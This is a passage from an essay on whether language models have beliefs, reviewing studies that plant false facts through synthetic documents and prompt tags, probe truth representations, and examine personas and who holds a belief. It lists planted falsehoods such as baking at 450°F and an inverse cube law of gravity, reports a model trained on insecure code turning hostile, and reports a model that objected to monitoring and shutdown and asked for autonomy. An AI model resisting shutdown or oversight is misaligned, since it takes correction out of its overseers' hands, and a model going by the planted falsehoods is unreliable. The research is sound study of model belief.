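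The documents worked less well for facts that the model had strong reasons to reject:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Use in related tasks | Under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Frequent, though the untrained model often favoured such claims too | Mostly survives |
| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Frequent | Mostly survives |
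| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Frequent | Mostly survives |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less frequent | Often fails |

Surviving a challenge is a good sign of belief only if the model considers the challenge. In a test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference to six planted facts. The model sometimes mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice and still settled on 450°F. But it rarely revised a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, whether that conclusion was true or false. Some of the robustness may therefore reflect a general tendency not to revise early conclusions. A person who knows a lot about baking should change her mind when she sees good evidence against 450°F.

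### When the signs of belief disagree

To look inside the models, Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on general knowledge and checked whether it rated the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. It did so for most facts with both the documents and the prompt, so its ratings couldn't be used to predict which method's claims would survive a challenge. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that what a truth direction marks as true can change with what the conversation calls for.

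In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether any linear probe could tell planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and left another 20 facts alone. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most planted falsehoods, but they missed all the document-trained false events set after the training data ended and three of the five set before it. For the falsehoods the probes missed, the behavioural and internal evidence agree.

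For the less plausible facts, it is unclear what the probes detected. Part of one probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, which might suggest that the model was only supposing the planted facts. Another part responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages. A model could believe a fact and still mark it as surprising, so Slocum and colleagues are right to caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the fact.

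A model's behaviour can also be inconsistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. On Schwitzgebel's view, this would be a borderline case of belief at best, since the model has only some of a believer's dispositions.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to reproduce the effect of training on documents without training a new model for every fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a tag before its document. They then put an unfamiliar fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. Requiring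 the model not to cite the prompt is stricter than belief requires, because someone who says she read on a sign that the bakery is closed may well believe it.

They also used Gurnee and colleagues' method of listing the words that a model's activations make likely. When the original model processed a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lists from its middle layers. In the trained model, these words hardly appeared, and the lists were like those for true facts. Yet the trained model was more likely to stop asserting a false fact under repeated questioning than models trained on documents about that one fact.

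The prompt-trained model could still believe the fact weakly, so this may not show that the lack of internal doubt is misleading. People also give up some beliefs easily, such as things they have heard only once, and they weren't pretending to believe them before. Researchers could test for weak belief by varying the quality of the objections. A weak believer should give way sooner to good evidence than to bare insistence, whereas a model that was only following the prompt might give way to either.

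Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded a version of the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This raised its scores on several tests, but they warn that these scores are harder to trust because the reward trained almost the same behavior that the tests measure.

### Learning a belief from reactions

In most of these experiments, researchers state the fact directly, either in documents or in a tag. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on reactions that someone with a particular belief might have, without stating the belief. They relied on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts, the rules they live by, how they cope,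 what they notice and how they explain events.

Wu and colleagues used six core beliefs in three pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 brief reactions to the same everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers took ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each model on each set of reactions.

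They then gave the models a questionnaire with 96 situations, written by clinicians. Each situation has six possible replies, one for each belief, and the reply with the highest average log probability per token counts as the model's choice. Five of the questionnaire's eight levels, such as coping and explaining events, cover things that weren't in the training. Before training, the models chose a given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often at these five levels.

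When a model chose a reply on the same side, positive or negative, as its training, the reply matched the trained belief 46 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. A model that had only become gloomier would have chosen all three negative beliefs more often, by about the same amount. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable". Clinicians who sorted the replies without seeing the answers also confused these two more than any other negative pair. Training on neutral reactions didn't have the same effect on which belief a model chose, and overlap in wording explained little of the effect.

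The "incapable" and "capable" versions answered about equally many factual questions correctly. When "I don't know" was added as an option, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both had got right without it. The phrase was in only four of its training replies, so the model hadn't simply learned to repeat it. Models trained on "worthless" were also less likely to state a need of their own. Wu and colleagues had predicted both effects, and both appeared in all five sets of models. The pair about being lovable had no clear effect of this kind.

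Some of Beck's model didn't carry over:

- The levels had no order. In Beck's model the core belief is the source of the other reactions, but the shifts were about equally large at every level, and changing which level the researchers trained revealed no direction of spread.
- A belief didn't have more effect in the situations it concerns. "Incapable" was no stronger in situations about achievement than in others.
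- Rating scales for traits such as self-esteem and loneliness moved in a positive or negative direction but generally didn't separate the three pairs.

A further check considerably weakens the questionnaire result. Wu and colleagues measured how probable each reply was after the instruction "Say something" and subtracted this from its score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same kind. Much of the effect therefore seems to be a tendency to say certain things whatever the question, whereas a belief should combine with the situation to produce a response. The results for "I don't know" are better evidence of belief, because they come from a task unlike the training.

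It is also unclear whom the belief is about. When Wu and colleagues reworded the questionnaire to ask about other people, Sam and Jordan, the models' choices shifted by nearly as much. A person who feels incapable usually doesn't expect everyone else to feel the same. The models may have learned how people in general react and applied this to themselves too. The researchers use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that fits the theory's predictions, and they didn't test how the models respond to evidence against a belief.

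### How separate are the beliefs?

The same experiments give some evidence against the claim that networks with the same belief have nothing in common. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training for each belief with different random seeds, the activations changed in nearly the same direction each time, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98. In the best cases, adding this direction to the activations of a model without that training shifted its choices towards the belief 30 to 60 per cent as much as the training did. However, these versions all started from the same trained model, so networks trained separately from scratch might have much less in common.

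Removing a belief from the weights worked less cleanly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the weight change that was specific to one belief. This lowered the share of choices matching that belief from 51.1 to 44.8 per cent, about a third of the way to chance. Removing the corresponding part for another belief of the same kind lowered it only to 49.9 per cent. The beliefs are therefore partly separate, but most of the model's preference for one remains after its supposedly specific part is removed.

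On the common-sense view, a belief also stays idle when it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues found that models from early versions of their training brought up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. They reduced this by adding the ordinary web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document. A model that brings up oven temperatures when asked about tax has stored something, but the belief isn't yet separate in the way Henry's belief about his keys is.

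No experiment here has tested the Clouseau example on a network. Researchers could train one model on both facts, that the hotel is closed and that the train is cancelled, ask it whether the butler is lying, and then change the activations for each fact separately. If blocking the hotel fact reversed the model's answer on some runs and blocking the train fact reversed it on others, it would make sense to say which belief the model had used. Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" for "ant" shows that such interventions can work for a single step of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the weights store each fact separately.

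The strongest evidence that planting a fact changes more than one belief comes from Sutradhar and Roger, who asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Some were places the researchers had made up, such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. The model trained on thousands of facts, each with its tag, kept most of this ability when the tag was absent or contained something unrelated.

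In the common-sense view, as Ramsey and colleagues accept, gaining one belief can lead to gaining others, but only if they are related to the first. An oven's temperature is unrelated to whether an invented river exists, so training on documents must also change something more general, perhaps how readily the model treats unfamiliar claims as fact.

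## What about belief do functional explanations leave unexplained?

After training on documents that assume cakes should be baked at 450°F, Llama writes oven code that uses that temperature and defends the figure when someone objects. A functional explanation of this behaviour describes the state that the training produced, what activates it and what it leads to. This leaves open whether the state is a belief or only a working assumption, and what makes it about ovens. It also leaves open whether the state belongs to the model, to one conversation or to a character the model plays, and whether anything without experiences can have beliefs.

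### Believing, accepting and playing a part

Suppose a caterer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the bakery will deliver her rolls by noon. She takes the delivery for granted when planning an office lunch, but not when planning a wedding, for which she orders spare rolls elsewhere. Although her estimate is the same both times, she reasons from different premises.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, calls taking something for granted in this way "acceptance". He argues that acceptance, like belief, guides action, and that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. People can also accept things they don't believe, as a lawyer might accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. The caterer orders no other rolls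 for the office, whereas if she were merely supposing that the rolls would arrive on time, she would only work out what would follow if they did.

Friedman and Duede point out that acceptances influence predictions, occur across subjects and have to cohere to some degree. A state in a language model could therefore do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still be an acceptance rather than a belief.

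Functionalists have a good reply, which is that these attitudes differ in their causes and effects. An explanation that can't tell them apart has described the role too coarsely, and a more detailed description should separate them:

| Attitude | Effect of new evidence | Effect of higher stakes | When the occasion is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Changes it | None | It remains |
| Acceptance | Can change it, but so can convenience | Can end it | It may lapse |
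| Supposition | Usually none while it lasts | Usually none | It lapses |
| Playing a part | Matters if it would matter to the character | None, unless they are a reason to stop | It lapses |

Friedman and Duede recommend varying the evidence and the practical stakes to distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose two users ask an assistant about the notice in the bakery window. One lives next door and wants a loaf, and the other would have to drive two hours to collect a wedding cake. The assistant should tell the second user to phone first whether it believes the notice or merely accepts it, so we can't tell which it does from the advice alone.

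In the equation Smolin and Wilder use, a model's choice depends on the odds of its estimate divided by the odds of its threshold for acting. The choice alone therefore can't show whether higher stakes changed the estimate or the threshold. Suppose the odds are 9 and 3, a ratio of 3. The ratio falls to 1 if higher stakes triple the threshold's odds to 9, or if they instead cut the estimate's odds to 3. The difference matters because a believer should respond to higher stakes by requiring more certainty. If the estimate drops although the evidence is the same, the state looks more like acceptance.

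Smolin and Wilder asked for probabilities without mentioning stakes and varied the payoffs only for decisions, so their data can partly show whether stakes change a model's probability estimate or only its decision. If the payoffs had changed the estimate, the model's cut-offs should have drifted from the stated thresholds, but GPT-5.6 Terra's stayed close to them. This is some evidence for a stable estimate, though the stakes were only points and cost ratios in a questionnaire. A stricter test would describe a serious risk and then ask for both the probability and the decision.

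Varying the context without varying the stakes is less informative. Some philosophers think a person's beliefs come in fragments, with different fragments active in different contexts, so a change between contexts could be a change in which belief is active.

Researchers can also vary the evidence. Suppose a bakery has opened on 9 of the last 10 Mondays, or on 90 of the last 100. Both records suggest a 90 per cent chance that it will open next Monday. If it then stays shut for five Mondays in a row, the share of Mondays on which it opened falls to 60 per cent in the shorter record but only to 86 per cent in the longer one. *Same Answer, Different Future* tested nine open-weight models on this kind of difference. Their responses depended less on the amount of evidence than on its form and on the question used to elicit the answer, and the largest models' responses matched the evidence no better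 than the smallest models' did. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a record of outcomes changed how the model continued the record but hardly changed the estimate it gave when asked for one. A state that affects only how a model continues a record lacks much of the role of a belief.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested role-playing more directly by comparing claims that people believed in a historical character's day with claims they did not. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that models played such characters convincingly but their representations of truth stayed largely intact, whether the role came from a prompt, from examples or from ordinary fine-tuning. A truth direction did reverse in Lampinen and colleagues' conversation about chakras, so the outcome may depend on how a model comes to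 play the role.

Mechanistic findings could close this gap. Once researchers locate the state that carries an estimate, they can raise the stakes and see whether that state changes or only the later steps do. They could also look for states that mark pretence, such as the ones that made the word "fictional" prominent when Claude played a character.

### What the states are about

A causal model describes how states affect one another, and in the examples so far, people have supplied the meaning of the inputs and outputs. For instance, we read the input "10" to the network that adds modulo 113 as the number ten. It could equally stand for 20, with "3" standing for 6 and so on, because if a + b = c modulo 113, then 2a + 2b = 2c as well. The weights, the circles and the answers would be the same. Multiplying by any number from 1 to 112 works equally well, so the network's causal structure fits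 112 readings of its inputs.

Ordinary beliefs raise a similar problem. Suppose two users in different towns type exactly the same message, that the bakery on Mill Street has closed. The model's activations will be the same, but the claim may be true in one town and false in the other. Chalmers describes the best-known case of this kind, Putnam's example of a distant planet where a liquid looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there who is internally just like someone on Earth has thoughts about that liquid, not about water.

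Functionalists can reply that a belief's role may extend beyond the system that has the belief. Lewis's description of Ana's belief included a notice and a supermarket, both outside her head. A causal model of a network usually starts and ends with tokens, so it leaves out the parts of the role that must connect the network's states to bakeries and ovens. Philosophers disagree about what provides that connection.

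On informational theories, a state is about whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. Models trained only on text do well by this standard. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Llama 2 in which linear probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the model's activations. Cities affect the model only through what people write. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a barometer's reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a fall in air pressure causes both.

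Correlation alone doesn't determine what a state represents, because the state correlates with every link in the causal chain that leads to it. Activations for "bakery" carry information about both bakeries and what people write about them. Chalmers notes that informational theories work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy.

Teleological theories try to identify the right link from the process of selection that favoured the state. Toads, for example, have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. On one such theory, the states represent objects of that kind because natural selection kept them for detecting such objects, which helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein, like Beckmann and Queloz, count training as a kind of selection. They don't think it matters that evolution relies on random mutation and training doesn't, since both processes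 give a state a function.

For a system trained on text, however, this answer doesn't settle whether its states track the world or what people write, since tracking either may reduce the error. Chalmers observes that later training often rewards true answers, which would favour states that track the world, but only where the people giving the rewards know the truth.

Inferential theories locate content in the conclusions a thinker draws. A related idea is that a set of representations must mirror the structure of its subject, as a map does. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this with GPT-3, a model trained only on text. After examples linking shades of red to numerical colour codes, it linked shades of blue to the right codes. It also learned to name the position of a 1 in a grid of 0s, and after examples of some compass directions, it could name others.

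When the grids were rotated so that "north" no longer pointed up, GPT-3 quickly learned the new directions from examples. This is good evidence that it had a structured set of ideas about direction. It also shows that the structure alone doesn't determine which direction each word refers to, since the same structure fits the world in any orientation. The examples supplied that link, much as people supply the meaning of "10".

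Bender and Koller (2020) think that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. They imagine a clever octopus that has never seen anything on land. It taps an undersea cable between two islands until it can imitate the messages of the two people who live there. Bender and Koller argue that when one of the islanders describes a catapult she has just invented, the octopus won't know what it is or how it works. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they reply that a capable enough one could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite transformers trained by Shai and colleagues, which learned to represent the hidden states of a process from its symbols alone. But those networks recovered only the structure of the process, and they would have had the same activations if another process with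 that structure had produced the symbols.

Many models now take images as well as text, which gives them a shorter causal route to cats and bakeries. One can still argue that models without that route have a more modest kind of content, which Chalmers calls "narrow" because it depends only on a system's internal states. The two users' messages about Mill Street have different truth conditions, but in both conversations the model takes it that the bakery the user means has closed, which is enough to explain why it recommends another shop.

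*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models plausibly can't have the intentions that meaning requires, and that they can't make up for this by deferring to human speakers or through conceptual roles. But its conclusion is about the text that models produce, while Goldstein and Levinstein's claim is about activations, which could carry information and guide behaviour even if nobody meant anything by the resulting words.

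Mechanistic findings can narrow this gap by showing what structure a state has, what information it carries and how the network uses that information. But on any theory that makes content depend on the state's history or surroundings, part of the gap will remain, because examining the activations can't reveal, for example, which Mill Street the user lives near.

### Whose belief is it?

Lewis's sentence about Ana is true only if there are states x and y *in Ana*. It's clear what counts as Ana, but for a language model, it isn't obvious what should take her place in the sentence. Suppose the notice gives Monday in one conversation and Friday in another. If a single model were the believer in both, it would hold contradictory beliefs at the same time.

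Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for what holds the beliefs. One is the model itself, meaning the function that its architecture and weights define. Chalmers rejects this because a function is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently across contexts to have a coherent set of beliefs. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because companies may send successive messages in one conversation to different data centres, and a single chip may process many conversations at once.

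A third candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of hardware. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers a slightly different candidate, a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. The thread can continue even if the company switches models halfway through. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to these entities, a term that leaves open whether they have genuine minds.

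Functionalists have a reason to treat the conversation as the believer, because beliefs have to be able to combine. What the model learned in training about opening hours can combine with the notice to produce an answer, but only in the conversation that contains the notice. The same state can't combine with anything in the conversation about Friday. On this approach, the believer is whatever contains a pattern of states that work together.

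The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) objects that nothing unifies such a believer. A model produces each token in a separate run, and he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also connects them. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on 100 earlier positions through 8 sets of stored values in each of 80 layers, which makes 64,000 links of 128 numbers each.

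Birch could answer that the model can recompute all of these numbers from the transcript, so they contain no extra information. But a believer's earlier states need to affect its later ones, whether or not someone could reconstruct them. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of Claude planning a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude represents "rabbit", and attention carries this representation forward through the next line, which begins "His hunger" and ends with "rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it would get the words but not the plan, and might finish with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a different model would be a different mind, and they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

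Their other two candidates depend on the characters, or personas, that models adopt. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then expressed hostility to people and gave harmful advice in its answers to half of the test questions about other subjects, whereas versions trained on secure code did so in none. Later studies traced such changes to persona vectors, directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Adding a persona vector to a model's activations produced the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait.

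Lu and colleagues (2026) mapped these differences more widely. They had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles, although its activations have thousands of dimensions. Reaching the same share took eight directions in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the direction with the most variation ran from roles like the usual helpful assistant to fantastical ones. In one conversation, a user gradually led Qwen to present itself as conscious, and its activations moved steadily away from the assistant end. Holding the activations near the assistant end stopped the behaviour.

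Beckmann and Butlin then tested whether the stored activations help sustain such a character. In a similar conversation with Qwen, they left the transcript unchanged but moved the stored activations for the model's own turns slightly towards the assistant character. Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten answers to "who are you?" before the change, and a language model in all ten afterwards. This is good evidence against Birch's claim that only the transcript and the weights connect a model's runs, though the experiment is preliminary and covers one model.

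A persona might be the believer if it is stable enough. On what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, a new mind appears in a conversation when the model switches personas. On the model-persona view, the same mind reappears whenever the model adopts the same persona, even in a different conversation. So on this view, a user who lost access to a conversation could find the same individual again by getting the model to adopt the same persona in a new one.

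Each view has problems. A new persona can still draw on everything earlier in the conversation, so the instance-persona view implies that a mind can begin with another's memories. By contrast, most people think that Phineas Gage survived as the same person, even though his character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head in an accident. The model-persona view brings back the problem of Monday and Friday, since one persona can believe different things in different conversations. It also requires personas to have clear boundaries, and there is still little evidence that they do.

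For belief, the evidence about roles matters more than the evidence about traits. If a model can play Darwin without changing its representations of truth, the beliefs belong to something other than the character. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that such roles are shallow and sit on top of a deeper persona. They cite Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that models with the kind of broad malice that Betley and colleagues produced did show wider changes in their representations of truth and reasoning.

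Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, with each piece of reasoning starting a separate branch of the conversation. To measure how much the believer can vary between branches, they asked for a probability several times in each branch. They then calculated the share of the variation in answers about one case that depended on which piece of reasoning came before. This share would be 1 if the answers differed only between branches, and 0 if the reasoning made no difference. It was typically about 0.5.

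So a model's estimate depends partly on the particular conversation, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's. The figure leaves out the differences between cases, so it doesn't mean that half of what a model believes comes from the conversation. If every answer about a patient fell between 58 and 62 per cent, the share could still be 0.5, even though the branches would hardly disagree. Answers from one branch also predicted answers from another fairly well, which suggests that the instances of a model have much in common.

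Mechanistic findings can help identify what holds a belief by showing which states combine, what carries them forward and whether personas have sharp boundaries, but they may not give a single answer. One could reasonably say that the model believes Paris is the capital of France, since every conversation has access to that fact, and that only one instance believes the bakery reopens on Monday.

### Does belief require consciousness?

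Some philosophers think that only conscious beings can have beliefs. They might require a believer to be capable of conscious judgement, or of the felt surprise that Schwitzgebel includes among a believer's dispositions. They can't require an experience to accompany every belief, because people keep their beliefs in dreamless sleep. A functionalist can answer that surprise has a causal role too. It makes people stop what they are doing and check again, and a model could also stop and check again when it learns that the bakery is open after all.

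Critics of functionalism reply that this leaves out how surprise feels. In 1978, Ned Block imagined giving everyone in China a radio and simple rules, so that together they would pass signals as neurons in a brain do and control an artificial body. The system would have the functional organisation of a mind, but many people doubt that it would feel anything beyond what the individual people feel.

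In an influential 1995 reply, Chalmers imagined replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour and judgements would stay the same, so if her experiences faded, she would still sincerely insist that they were as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that any system with the right functional organisation is conscious. But he doesn't think the organisation explains consciousness, because someone could know everything about what a system computes and still not see why it should feel like anything to be that system. He thinks this gap is much wider for consciousness than for belief.

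Some philosophers try to close the gap by explaining the quality of an experience in terms of how similar it is to other experiences. Seeing red, for example, is more like seeing orange than like seeing yellow. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the representations of colour words in text-trained models partly match people's judgements of how similar colours look. If these philosophers are right, such models may meet one condition for experiencing colour. Critics will say the result shows how easily a system can satisfy that condition.

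A model's own reports don't help much in determining whether it has experiences. Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious, and it then objected to monitoring and shutdown and asked for autonomy. Beckmann and Butlin removed such a claim with a small change to stored activations. Researchers can therefore switch these claims on or off without knowing whether they are true, though neither result shows that the models lack experiences.

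Whether belief requires consciousness also affects what we should count as the believer. Birch thinks that, of the candidates, only a single run of the model or a physical machine could plausibly be conscious. If he is right and belief requires consciousness, the virtual instance would have no beliefs, even though treating it as the believer best explains how beliefs combine over a conversation.

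One can avoid the dispute by using a different concept. According to Chalmers, Schwitzgebel introduced "belief*", a version of belief designed to set aside questions about consciousness. Chalmers's generalised attitudes serve a similar purpose. He suspects that "belief" covers several notions, some of which may require consciousness and some not, and that arguments about which of them is really belief are therefore partly about how to use the word.

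This omission does not weaken explanations of behaviour. If two systems have the same functional organisation and only one is conscious, the same explanation by belief* will predict what both of them do. Mechanistic findings alone do not explain the felt side of belief, because they only describe the organisation in more detail, and its connection with experience is in dispute. They would become relevant if researchers had a well-supported theory of which processes produce consciousness, because they could then look for those processes in a network.
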